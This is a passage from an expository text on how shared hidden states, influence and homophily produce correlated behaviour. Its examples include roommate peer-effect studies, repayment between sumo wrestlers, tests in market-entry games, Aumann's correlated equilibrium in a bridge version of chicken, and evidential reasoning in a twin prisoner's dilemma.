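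Influence can also look like the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people had one of two fixed traits and formed ties mostly with others who had the same trait. They first chose by coin toss, and at each step after that, a randomly chosen person nearly always copied a randomly chosen neighbour. After 3,000 steps, one choice had become associated with one trait, although the trait never affected anyone's choice. The association could reverse within a single run. A survey at any one moment would have suggested that people with the same trait choose alike because of it.

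Researchers can identify influence if they can measure all the traits through which similarity affects behaviour, or all those through which it affects friendship. One study of how an online service spread matched users on 46 characteristics, but the effect of any unmeasured trait behind both friendship and adoption would still have been counted as influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes sufficiently rich data as expensive and available network data as very unlikely to be adequate. Elwert and Christakis instead compared two contacts who are equally similar to a person but only one of whom could have influenced that person. If the person's behaviour depends more on that contact's behaviour than on the other's, the difference is presumably due to influence.

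Shalizi and Thomas also suggest, more tentatively, a test that ignores friendships. The researcher splits the population at random into two halves, checks whether one half's past behaviour helps predict the other half's later behaviour, and averages the result over many splits. Homophily cannot create a correlation in this test because the researcher does not pair people by friendship. But the test may have very little power, and a lasting shock to the whole population, such as a recession, would also produce a positive result.

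### Roommates assigned at random

Random assignment prevents similar people from choosing each other. In *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, Sacerdote (2000) studied how roommates affect one another at Dartmouth College, which assigned first-year students to rooms and dormitories at random. The sample had 1,589 students, according to *Roommates and Peer Effects in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Sacerdote found effects on students' grades and on whether they joined a fraternity or similar group, but not on their choice of major.

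With random assignment, roommates' characteristics on arrival are independent, so any correlation between their later grades beyond chance must come from something that happened afterwards. That could still be a shared state, such as a broken heater or a noisy neighbour that lowers both roommates' grades. If such conditions accounted for 10% of the variance in grades, the grades of roommates who ignored each other would have a correlation of 0.1. If all rooms were identical, the correlation would be the same if each roommate's grade moved by about 0.05 points for every point of the other's.

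Sacerdote's more detailed results show an effect on grades within rooms but not across the dormitory, so conditions that affect the whole building equally can't explain it. For fraternities, there were effects at both levels. Sacerdote also concluded that roommates' behaviour after arrival mattered more than the skills or information they brought with them. This is the kind of evidence most open to the objection about shared rooms, because a bad room can affect both students' behaviour after they arrive.

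A roommate's behavior before college is better evidence, because the room cannot have caused it. Kremer and Levy (2003), in *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use Among College Students*, studied a large state university that assigned roommates by lottery. Men whose roommates had drunk alcohol in the year before college had grade averages a quarter of a point lower than men whose roommates had not. Among men who had drunk frequently before college, having a roommate who had also done so lowered the average by two thirds of a point. The effect persisted and may have grown over time. A noisy room cannot explain these differences, because the lottery made a roommate's earlier drinking independent of the quality of the room.

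The lottery does not show which feature of the roommates mattered. Their drinking at college could have affected the other student (endogenous influence), but so could another trait common among drinkers (contextual influence). Women's grades did not depend on their roommates' earlier drinking, and students' grades did not depend on their roommates' high school grades, test scores or family background. Kremer and Levy concluded that roommates are more likely to change a student's preferences than their abilities or resources.

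*Peer Effects in Higher Education* (Winston and Zimmerman, 2003) found that at two of three schools, students with middling test scores got somewhat lower grades if their roommate had scored in the bottom 15%. Students with the highest scores often seemed unaffected.

### Sumo wrestlers on the margin

When nobody assigns partners at random, researchers can look for occasions when one agent has more at stake than the other. Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt did this with sumo wrestling in 2002. A professional wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament, and an eighth win greatly improves his rank. Near the end of a tournament, a wrestler is on the margin if he can still finish with exactly eight wins and seven losses.

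A sumo wrestler on the margin who wins unusually often may just be trying harder. One wrestler's win is the other's loss, so extra effort by one changes the other's results even if the other's effort stays the same. No-signalling can therefore fail for results while it holds for effort. The next bout between the same two wrestlers is more revealing. If the opponent deliberately lost the earlier bout in return for a favour, the winner may deliberately lose this one.

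Kashaev and colleagues reconstructed this part of the study and extended it to a longer period. They took bouts with exactly one wrestler on the margin from the last three days of a tournament. They compared that wrestler's chance of winning his next bout against the same opponent with his chance in their two meetings before the margin bout.

| Result of the margin bout | Change, 1989–2000 | Change, 1983–2019 |
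|---|---|---|
| Wrestler on the margin won | −9.4 percentage points | −6.8 percentage points |
| Wrestler on the margin lost | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| All margin bouts | −5.9 | −4.5 |

The changes after a win are more than five standard errors from zero in both periods, while those after a loss are within one. The reconstruction's regression coefficient for the next meeting is −0.056, close to the published −0.062.

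Repayment fits both rows of the table. Extra effort on the margin does not explain why the winner should do badly later. A general taste for revenge could explain that, but then wrestlers who lost on the margin should also do better at their next meeting, and they did not.

Kashaev and colleagues also tested the link between meetings without a regression. Their model assumed that each wrestler's effort depends only on the wrestler's current stakes and a hidden type, which can be correlated across the two wrestlers and across meetings. Under this model, who was on the margin last time cannot affect a later meeting in which neither wrestler is on the margin. They studied 344 pairs in which each wrestler had been the one on the margin at some time, and labelled one wrestler in each pair in advance. The labelled wrestler won 47.0% of later meetings after having been on the margin, and 55.7% after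 the opponent had been. The test rejected the model (p = 0.0225).

This result depends on the assumption that nothing carries over from the first meeting. If effort can depend on past stakes and results, the model fits any such data. The rejection therefore shows that the two meetings are linked, but the link could be an injury from a hard-fought bout rather than repayment. The evidence for repayment comes mainly from the difference between winners and losers, which is harder to explain by injury.

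### Football teams that need only a draw

Before their last group match at the 2004 European Championship, Denmark and Sweden both knew that a 2–2 draw would put them through and eliminate Italy, and they drew 2–2. Kashaev and colleagues mention the match only as motivation, and their test does not single it out.

They apply the separability test to final-round group matches from the twelve championships between 1980 and 2024. A team's decision problem depends on the standings before kickoff. They call a team draw-safe if a draw would secure direct qualification under at least two of the three possible results of the group's other match. If only a win would do so, the team is not draw-safe. Both teams fit one of these descriptions in 53 of the 92 matches.

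| Draw-safe teams | Matches | Draws | Home wins | Away wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Away team only | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Home team only | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 13 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The theory concerns the teams' choices of high or low effort, but the records contain only results. Kashaev and colleagues assume that a team that tries harder than its opponent wins, and that equal effort leads to a draw. A win then reveals both teams' efforts, while a draw reveals only that they were equal. The test statistic measures how far the observed shares of results are from the closest separable model. Its value is 12.77, above the 5% critical value of 9.49 (p = 0.015). The test rejects separability at every reported setting of its tuning parameter, with p between 0.004 and 0.033.

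None of the CHSH inequalities fails. They depend only on how often the two efforts match, which here means how often the teams draw, and the four scores lie between −1.14 and −0.63. Kashaev and colleagues suspect that the rejection comes from violations of no-signalling, and the table supports this. Under the assumed rule, a home team that is not draw-safe tried hard in every match it won and in none that it lost, and its effort in the draws is unknown. It therefore tried hard in 46% to 77% of matches against opponents who also needed a win, but in only 12.5% to 37.5% of matches against draw-safe ones. Separability requires the same underlying rate to fit both ranges, which is impossible because they don't overlap.

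But when both teams were draw-safe, they drew 4 of 13 matches, exactly as often as when neither was. One wouldn't expect this pattern if the draws were arranged.

Kashaev and colleagues present the result as evidence against separability in this sample, not as evidence of cheating. They say it could also arise because teams adapt to common information, coordinate tacitly, or differ in ways related to their standing in the group, or because the assumed rule linking effort to results is wrong. The last two explanations seem especially plausible. Draw-safe teams have usually had better results so far, so they may be stronger opponents. Under the assumed rule, the best team in the tournament draws with the worst whenever they try equally hard.

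### Leftover correlation in models of market entry

Economists also study decisions such as market entry with models that predict conditional independence. It may seem that firms who care about their rivals' decisions must make correlated choices, but in the usual model they need not. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, describe players who all observe public conditions X, such as a town's population. Each player also has private information, such as its own cost of entry Uᵢ. In the equilibria they study, firm i follows a cutoff rule:

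enter exactly when Uᵢ ≤ uᵢ*(X).

A firm's cutoff for entry depends on how likely its rivals are to enter, but the firm decides without seeing their choices. If private costs are independent given the observed market conditions X, and the firms play the same equilibrium in every market with the same X, their choices are also independent given X. Rivalry then changes each firm's probability of entry without making the choices correlated among markets with the same X.

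Liu and colleagues note that real data often violate this prediction. The leftover correlation might mean that firms play different equilibria in different markets, that they know something about the market that the analyst doesn't, or that their private information is correlated.

Suppose two firms attract more customers if both open in the same town. Before its private cost, entry is worth 5.49p − 2.75 to each firm, where p is the probability that the other enters. The private costs are independent draws from a standard logistic distribution. If each firm expects the other to enter with probability 0.9, entry is worth about 2.2, and the cost is below that 90% of the time, so the expectation is correct. By the same calculation, an expectation of 0.1 is also correct. If half the towns are in each equilibrium, the result is the two-firm table. The hidden state is then which equilibrium a town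 is in, and demand is the same in every town.

Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang developed a test based on this reasoning in 2012. If private information is independent given X, and X includes every public condition that matters, any correlation that remains after conditioning on X means the data come from more than one equilibrium. With two firms, the sign of the correlation also indicates whether each firm's presence helps or hurts the other. Firms that benefit from each other's presence both enter more often in one equilibrium than in another, so their choices are positively correlated. If the firms compete, one enters more often and the other less often when the equilibrium changes, so the correlation is negative.

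This test can mislead an analyst who has missed a market condition that the firms can see. If the firms know that half the towns will soon get a new railway station, their choices can be correlated even if each condition has only one equilibrium. In 2019 Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira studied when data can distinguish this case from one with several equilibria. Their approach can begin with a latent class model, which recovers each firm's probability of entry in each hidden class of markets if there are enough firms.

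The analyst next needs a variable that directly affects one firm's profit but not the other's, such as the distance from firm B's warehouse. B enters less often when its warehouse is farther away, and A's response shows how much A's profit depends on B's entry. If A's response to B's probability of entry follows the same curve in both classes, the classes can be two equilibria of one game. If the curves differ, the firms must be responding to a condition the analyst has not observed.

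This comparison is harder because the classes have no labels. The analyst has to decide which class of towns near B's warehouse corresponds to which class of distant towns, and a wrong match gives the wrong curves. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that the classes can be matched if, for example, the unobserved condition only adds a fixed amount to profit.

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that private costs are independent. Without further restrictions, their model can fit almost any pattern of choices, so it can always account for leftover correlation. It becomes testable if the public conditions are independent of the private costs. The probability that both firms enter must then be a fixed, increasing function of their individual probabilities of entry. For example, if firms A and B each enter half the time in small towns and half the time in large towns, the probability that both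 enter must be the same in small and large towns.

The same function shows how likely each firm thinks the other is to enter. Suppose a change in conditions raises A's probability of entry from 0.50 to 0.52, leaves B's unchanged, and raises the probability that both enter from 0.41 to 0.42. B then also enters in half of the additional cases where A enters, so when A is just willing to enter, it expects B to enter with a probability of about one half. Combined with variables that affect only one firm's profit, such as the warehouse distance, these expectations help separate the effect of competition from the correlation between the firms' costs.

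None of these methods tests all the explanations at once. De Paula and Tang, like Aguirregabiria and Mira, assume that private information is independent given the public conditions, including any the analyst doesn't observe. Liu and colleagues allow private information to be correlated, but treat multiple equilibria and unobserved conditions as extensions of their main model. An analyst therefore has to justify some of these assumptions with knowledge of the market, such as how firms estimate their costs or whether they buy their forecasts from the same agency.

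### What each pattern rules out

The entries below assume that the pattern is not due to sampling error and that the design worked as intended.

| Pattern in the data | What it rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group behave alike | Unrelated choices | Influence, shared circumstances, like joining like |
| Randomly assigned partners behave alike | Like joining like | Influence, circumstances they share after assignment |
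| An agent's behaviour depends on a randomly assigned partner's earlier traits | Shared circumstances as the whole explanation | Influence through the partner's behaviour or other traits |
| An agent's choices depend on another's stakes | A shared state with a fixed distribution and separate responses | Influence, a state that varies with the stakes |
| Results depend on who had more at stake in an earlier meeting | Effort that depends only on type and current stakes | Repayment, other lasting effects of the earlier meeting |
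| Firms' choices are correlated given observed conditions | Independent private information with a single equilibrium and no unobserved condition | Several equilibria, an unobserved condition, correlated private information |

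## Putting a shared state into a game

When agents are affected by one another's choices, a shared state can explain what they do only if each agent has a reason to respond to it. Game theorists usually start from Nash equilibrium, in which each player follows a plan that is best for that player given the others' plans. If the plans involve chance, each player randomises separately, so their choices are independent.

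Aumann extended this idea in 1974 to plans that depend on a shared state, and simplified the definition in the 1987 paper that contains the business-school remark. A correlated equilibrium has four parts:

1. Chance selects a state from a distribution that all the players know.
2. Each player sees a private signal about the state.
3. Each player takes the action that a plan assigns to that signal.
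4. No player, after any signal, expects to gain by taking a different action while the others follow the plan.

Each action depends only on its player's own signal, so the actions are conditionally independent given a state that includes all the signals. The first three parts are therefore the usual hidden-state representation, and the fourth adds incentives.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can wait or go. Each cell of the table lists driver A's payoff and then driver B's.

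| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each driver waits with probability 2/3. Waiting then gives an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and going gives 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy. The drivers crash with probability 1/9.

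Now suppose an attendant draws one of three equally likely cards. Card 1 means that A goes and B waits, card 2 that both wait, and card 3 that B goes and A waits. The attendant tells A only whether the card is card 1, and B only whether it is card 3. Every outcome except the crash has probability 1/3, so each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Both incentive conditions hold:

- A driver whose signal means "go" knows that the other will wait. Going pays 7, and waiting would pay 6.
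- A driver whose signal means "wait" thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go. Waiting pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going would pay (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

If the attendant showed the card to both drivers, the plan would fail. On card 2, each driver would know that the other was about to wait, and would go. More generally, if the whole state is public, the drivers have the same information about it, so they must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every state, and the overall result can only be a mixture of these equilibria. The three equilibria give the two drivers total payoffs of 9, 9 and 28/3, so no mixture gives them more than 28/3 in total, or 14/3 each if their payoffs are equal. To get 5 each, the drivers must each see only part of the state.

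Aumann's original example gave each player three options, with the payoffs of chicken in the corners of the payoff table. Forges and Ray (2024) reproduce it in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review of fifty years of work on the idea. The extra options remove the two lopsided equilibria. The best Nash equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 14/3, but the three cards still give each player 5.

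### Which patterns a shared state can sustain

To find every correlated equilibrium of a game, we can restrict attention to signals that recommend an action. If a player would not gain by departing from the plan after any detailed signal, the same is true when the player learns only which action the signal calls for, because the expected gain is then an average of gains that are all zero or negative. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a player takes action a while the others take the combination b, and let u be that player's payoff. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if

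Σ_b p(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every player, every action a and every alternative a′. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also one, which is not generally true of Nash equilibria.

In the bridge game, the best equal payoff the attendant can achieve under these conditions is 5.25, slightly better than 5. The drivers get this payoff when both wait with probability 1/2 and each goes alone with probability 1/4. If the chance that both wait were any higher, a driver told to wait would be tempted to go.

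Incentives can also rule out a shared state altogether. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. A public coin toss that chose the defector would give each player 3 on average. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the plan is not an equilibrium. Forges and Ray list other games in which correlation does not help, including zero-sum games between two players. In a standard model where firms choose how much to produce, with linear demand and constant costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

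In laboratory games, people often follow recommendations, but not always. Forges and Ray report a version of chicken in which subjects followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. In another experiment, the researchers chose the payoffs so that following either recommendation gained a player 3 points on average. Subjects still followed "wait" 75% of the time and "go" 65%. Some may have cared about the other player's payoff or doubted that the other player would wait, but the choices alone do not show which.

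### Correlated beliefs about several opponents

With three players, two can share information that the third lacks. We can describe one of Aumann's games as being between two firms and a supplier. Firms A and B each choose the north or the south. If the supplier serves both regions, all three get 2 when the firms choose the same region and nothing otherwise. If the supplier instead specialises in one region, each firm gets at most 1, and the supplier gets 3 if both firms are there.

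No Nash equilibrium of this game gives any player more than 1. But if A and B watch a coin toss that the supplier cannot see, and both go north on heads and south on tails, everyone can get 2. The supplier serves both regions because specialising would give it only 1.5 on average. If the supplier saw the coin, it would specialise in the right region, and the firms would get nothing.

A supplier who cannot see the coin believes that the firms' actions are correlated. Whether a theory allows such beliefs can change which actions count as rational. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players' actions, where that belief gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves best replies to such beliefs, and so on. Independent rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984, requires each player to regard the others'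 actions as independent of one another. Correlated rationalizability drops this requirement. In a two-player game, each player has only one opponent, so the two concepts are the same.

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) gives a three-player game in which they differ. We can describe the players as two firms, A and B, which each enter a market or stay out, and an investor, who backs one of three bets.

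| The investor's bet | Payoff to the investor | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | 1 if A enters | 1 if it enters |
| The firms match | 0.7 if they make the same choice | 2 if they make the same choice |
| A stays out | 1 if A stays out | 1 if it enters |

All other payoffs are zero. If the investor's beliefs follow the original two-firm table, the bet on matching pays 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574 on average, and each of the other bets pays 0.5, so the investor should bet on matching.

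If the investor must treat the firms' choices as independent, betting that they match is never best. Let u be the probability that A enters and v the probability that B does. The firms match with probability vu + (1 − v)(1 − u). This is a weighted average of u and 1 − u, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The expected payoff from betting on a match is therefore at most 0.7 times that larger number, while one of the other bets has an expected payoff equal to it. The firms can work this out too, so each is sure that entering pays 1 and staying out pays nothing. Both enter, and the investor bets on A's entry and gets 1.

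Brandenburger and Dekel consider independence appropriate when the players are in separate rooms and the model includes every device that could correlate their choices, but prefer correlated beliefs when the players may have seen many things that the model omits. Outside a laboratory, an observer can seldom rule out that the players have seen such things.

Both forms of rationalizability also correspond to a kind of equilibrium. In a subjective correlated equilibrium, the players may start with different probabilities for the state. An a posteriori equilibrium also requires each player's action to be best after every signal, including signals to which that player gave probability zero. Without this requirement, a player could plan a foolish action for a signal they are sure will never come, and an opponent who thinks the signal likely would respond to that plan.

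Brandenburger and Dekel proved that the payoffs players can expect under correlated rationalizability are exactly those they can expect, after seeing their signals, in some a posteriori equilibrium. We can build the equilibrium by imagining a mediator who recommends a rationalizable action to each player. The recommendation leads the player to a belief about the others' actions that makes the recommended action a best reply. The players' beliefs need not be consistent with each other, because the players may have different priors.

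The corresponding result for independent rationalizability requires conditional independence, meaning that whatever signal a player receives, they must regard the others' signals as independent of one another. The conditioning is on the player's own signal, not on the full hidden state. Requiring independence only before anyone sees a signal would not be enough, because a player could still hold correlated beliefs after a signal of probability zero.

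Nash equilibrium needs stronger assumptions. Brandenburger and Dekel derive it by also assuming that no player's signal changes that player's beliefs about the others, and that any two players agree about what another player will do. The drivers at the bridge violate the first assumption, because a driver who gets a "go" signal is certain that the other will wait, but a driver who gets a "wait" signal is not.

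### Signals from outside the game

The attendant's card comes from outside the game, because it is not one of the drivers' options or payoffs. Real players may have a mediator, such as a traffic light, but many do not. Forges and Ray cite results by Imre Bárány and Elchanan Ben-Porath in which players produce correlated equilibria by exchanging messages before they act. They also describe regret matching, a rule by which players who meet repeatedly shift towards actions that would have given them higher payoffs in the past. Even without an attendant, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria over time.

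In *Intrinsic correlation in games*, Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008) proposed a source of correlation inside the game. A player may think that the others' choices are correlated because their beliefs are. These beliefs form a hierarchy that starts with what a player expects the others to do, then what the player thinks they expect, and so on. In the investor's game, each firm may enter if it expects the other to enter, and stay out if it expects the other to stay out. An investor who thinks the firms hold matching expectations can then bet that their choices will match without supposing that they saw the same coin.

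Two conditions make this precise. We can state them for the investor's beliefs about firms A and B, whose hierarchies are h and k:

- Conditional independence: given both hierarchies, A's choice is independent of B's.
- Sufficiency: given A's own hierarchy, B's hierarchy provides no further information about A's choice, and likewise with the firms reversed.

Together they require the investor's beliefs to satisfy

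P(a, b | h, k) = P(a | h) P(b | k).

This is Brandenburger's earlier condition for private signals, applied to the hierarchies instead. Every player's beliefs about every other player must have this form, but the individual probabilities can be strictly between 0 and 1.

Conditional independence rules out cases where both firms watch and respond to a coin toss that doesn't change their beliefs about each other's play. Sufficiency rules out cases where a firm's choice varies with its rival's state of mind in a way that its own beliefs don't reflect. If each firm could have only one hierarchy of beliefs, the investor would have to treat their choices as independent.

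This approach has the advantage that players already need beliefs about one another's actions to choose their own, whereas a coin is an extra assumption. But something must still have correlated those beliefs. Du (2012), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Higher Order Beliefs about Play*, suggests a previous interaction or a common event, either of which would be a shared state in the ordinary sense.

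### When beliefs are enough

Du studies a stricter condition. An equilibrium is intrinsic if a player with a given hierarchy of beliefs always takes the same action. For a set of actions, Du shows how to tell whether players with possibly different priors can play all of them in such an equilibrium:

1. For each action, find the beliefs about the others' actions in the set that make it a best reply. Every action must have at least one.
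2. Keep the actions that have exactly one such belief.
3. Among these, drop any action whose belief gives positive probability to an action outside the kept set. Repeat until nothing more drops out.
4. Check that no player has two remaining actions with the same belief.

The set passes if and only if step 4 succeeds. An action that is a best reply to two beliefs is also a best reply to every mixture of them, so we can choose from infinitely many hierarchies and give each such action its own. For an action that drops out in step 3, there is only one belief about what the others will do, but there are many possible beliefs about why they will do it. The remaining actions leave no such choice.

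Du applies the test to a game in which one player chooses the row and the other the column. Each player has four actions, but z and w always give the same payoffs, so they share a column here.

| | x | y | z or w |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| b | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| c | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| d | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Actions a and b are each a best reply only if the row player gives x and y probability 1/2 each. Action x is a best reply only if the column player is certain of a, and y only if the column player is certain of b. So these four actions survive to step 4, where a and b fail because the same belief supports both. A row player who chooses a and one who chooses b agree about what the column player will do, what the column player believes, and everything further up the hierarchy, so their beliefs cannot explain why one chooses a and the other b. Since x and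 y require certainty of a and b respectively, they cannot be played either.

Brandenburger and Friedenberg's two conditions exclude nothing here, because the game has only two players. The exclusion under Du's condition also depends on exact ties in the payoffs. Du (2009), in *A Note on Intrinsic Correlation*, credits Brandenburger and Friedenberg with observing that, for generic payoffs, intrinsic correlation excludes no action that survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. Even with outside signals, players who start from the same probabilities could never choose a or b. If a had positive probability, the row player would have to consider y likely alongside a, but the column player chooses y only when certain of b.

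When the players do share the same initial probabilities, Du finds that "most" correlated equilibria are intrinsic. The correlated equilibria of a finite game form a region with flat faces and finitely many corners, and an equilibrium is intrinsic if it is not a corner. If the equilibrium splits into unconnected parts, this condition applies to each part. Corners can also be intrinsic. The drivers' equilibrium that pays 5.25 is a corner, but it is intrinsic because the drivers' beliefs determine their actions. A driver who goes is certain that the other will wait, while a driver who waits believes the other will wait with probability 2/3. Once the drivers have these beliefs, they don't need the attendant's card.

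The equilibrium in which the drivers randomise separately is not intrinsic, because each driver believes the other will wait with probability 2/3, regardless of their own action. Du shows that the same is true of every Nash equilibrium with randomisation in a generic two-player game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only correlated equilibrium is for each player to randomise evenly, so the game has no intrinsic equilibrium. "Most" therefore refers to the volume of the region, and a game with a single equilibrium may have no intrinsic equilibrium.

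Alexander Peysakhovich showed that the difficulty disappears if players may privately randomise after forming their beliefs. Players who respond only to what they expect the others to do can then produce every correlated equilibrium.

### Games with unknown payoffs

So far, the players have known the payoffs. If they do not, the analyst must decide whether one player's action can be correlated with the unknown payoffs in ways the model's signals do not explain.

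Suppose demand is high or low with equal probability, and firm B is indifferent between opening in the north and in the south. B's location suits demand if B opens in the north when demand is high or in the south when it is low. If firm A enters, it gains 3 when B's location suits demand and loses 4 otherwise. If neither firm knows anything about demand, it seems B's location should suit demand half the time. Entry would then pay A −0.5 on average, so A should stay out.

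Now add two fair coins, one seen only by A and one only by B, and let demand be high exactly when the coins match. Neither coin alone is informative about demand, so both firms still consider high and low demand equally likely, each knows that the other does, and so on. But suppose B opens in the north on heads and in the south on tails. When A's coin shows heads, demand is high exactly when B's coin also shows heads, so B's location always suits demand and A gains 3 by entering.

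The two descriptions agree on everything the firms believe about demand and about each other's beliefs about demand, but they give different predictions. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris introduced interim correlated rationalizability, which allows a player to believe that the others' actions are correlated with the payoffs in any way, as long as those actions are themselves rationalizable. It gives the same prediction whenever players have the same hierarchies of beliefs about payoffs. In the example, A may enter under either description. This prediction is weaker, but an analyst should accept it unless there is good reason to think the model lists every signal the firms have.

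*The Comparison of Information Structures in Games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) treats the same problem with a common prior. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a mediator who knows the payoffs and all the players' signals recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from it. The outcomes are exactly those that could arise in equilibrium if the players had the signals in the model and possibly some additional ones. An analyst can therefore find all these outcomes without listing the additional signals.

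This can widen a prediction considerably even with a single firm. Suppose entry pays 3 if demand is high and −4 if it is low, each with probability 1/2. A firm with no further information stays out. But if the firm may have information that the analyst does not see, its probability of entry can be anything from 0 to 7/8. It reaches 7/8 if the firm gets a signal to enter whenever demand is high and three quarters of the time when demand is low. Entry after that signal pays zero on average, so the firm is willing to enter. If the analyst knew that the firm always observes demand, the only possible probability of entry would be 1/2.

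These mediators can condition their recommendations on the players' circumstances, which separability rules out. Brandenburger's impossibility result therefore does not limit Bayes correlated equilibrium, but Bayes correlated equilibrium is also harder to refute with data on choices. Several definitions lie between this permissive one and one in which the mediator knows nothing about the players, and in 1993 Forges described five of them as legitimate.

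### Rationality and the common prior

In the 1987 paper, Aumann argued that correlated equilibrium follows from rationality. If the players have a common prior and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. A common prior means that the players agree on the probability of every state of the world before receiving any information.

The proof takes the complete state of the world, including what everyone does, as the shared state. Each player's action is best given that player's information, so it is also best on average over all the situations in which the player takes it. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, rational players could have reached any correlated equilibrium in this way.

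The argument depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann defended it by arguing that probabilities differ from tastes, because we can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is but not what we should like. People with different information may reasonably disagree, but he saw no rational basis for disagreement between people who have always had the same information. Many who regard probabilities as degrees of belief, such as de Finetti, would not accept this.

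Without a common prior, rational players can do almost anything that is not dominated. Aumann's example is a zero-sum game with three options for each player. Under standard reasoning, each player chooses a safe option, and the row player wins 1 while the column player loses 1. The players can instead use their other two options, where the row player wins 9 if they match and loses 9 if they differ. If the row player thinks they will match two times in three and the column player thinks they will differ two times in three, each expects to win 3. Neither wants to switch back to the safe option, because they would expect to win only 2.

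Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that Bayesian theory alone does not determine what players will expect of one another, and that the answer must come from psychology. Aumann replied that they had ignored how a rational player must reason about the others' reasoning. Brandenburger and Dekel's result suggests that each side is partly right. Reasoning about rationality excludes actions that are not rationalizable, but in many games, including chicken, every action is rationalizable, so any restriction on play has to come from a common prior.

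Other critics doubt that a common prior has a clear meaning. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023, first published in 1998), Faruk Gul objected that Aumann's model can be read in two ways, neither of which supports Aumann's conclusion. If the states only encode what the players now believe, there was never an earlier stage at which they held a prior. If there was such a stage, the model assumes more than Bayesian theory does. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, which Gul wrote with Dekel, similarly argues that reasons for treating the model as commonly known are not reasons to think that players have a prior over its states.

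Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answered by characterising local versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. Du attributes to Yossi Feinberg a related criterion: beliefs are consistent with a common prior if the players' disagreement cannot be common knowledge. In the zero-sum game, it is common knowledge that both players expect to win, so their beliefs fail this criterion.

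This gives the assumption a meaning, but makes it very hard to test. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, showed this for any finite model in which the players' priors differ but agree on which states are possible. For any number N, another finite model has a common prior and gives the players the same first N orders of belief as the original. Both players in the zero-sum game could therefore have a common prior and expect to win 3, and each could know this about the other to a thousand levels. Their expectations could not be common knowledge, which requires every level. So asking players a finite number of questions about their beliefs cannot refute the assumption unless one of them considers possible what another excludes.

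Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, questions the other premise, that we can treat a player in a game as an ordinary Bayesian decision maker. For such a decision maker, the result of acting on one piece of information must not depend on what the person would have done with another. Frahm illustrates how this can fail with an all-knowing being who tosses a coin and then offers someone an honest or a dishonest life. The being rewards honesty on heads and dishonesty on tails, but only if the person would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Someone who chooses honesty on heads and dishonesty on tails therefore never gets the reward, while someone who always chooses honesty gets it half the time.

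Frahm argues that every game with imperfect information violates the condition. That claim seems too strong for the drivers at the bridge, because neither can see or respond to what the other would have done after a different card. Frahm's objection is more serious when players can predict one another's whole plans.

Aumann's model also assigns probabilities to a player's own choice, which Gul considers a separate problem. This may make it look as if players learn what others will do by observing their own choices. Aumann replied that a player conditions on the information that led to the choice, not on the choice itself. A driver with a "go" card is certain, because of the card, that the other will wait, and would remain certain even after deciding to wait too. Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria instead let a player's beliefs about the others vary with the action the player is considering.

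## Deciding when one's own choice is evidence about the shared state

The drivers at Aumann's bridge learn about each other from their cards, and they learn nothing more from their own choices. An agent without a card may have no better evidence about another agent's choice than its own choice. If two people think very alike and face the same decision, each can expect the other to do whatever they do. Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices here because they differ on whether an agent should act on such evidence.

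### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

Twins A and B sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 4 | 1 |

Suppose their upbringing left both of them trusting or both of them wary, with equal probability. A trusting twin cooperates with probability 0.9 and a wary one with probability 0.1, and their choices are independent given the upbringing. This is the two-firm example with "cooperate" in place of "enter", so the twins act alike with probability 0.82.

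Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their expected payoff conditional on performing them. If A cooperates, B also cooperates with probability 0.82, so cooperating is worth 0.82 × 3 = 2.46. Defecting is worth 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.54. If the twins act alike with probability q whichever act A chooses, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting 4 − 3q, so an evidential agent cooperates whenever q exceeds 2/3.

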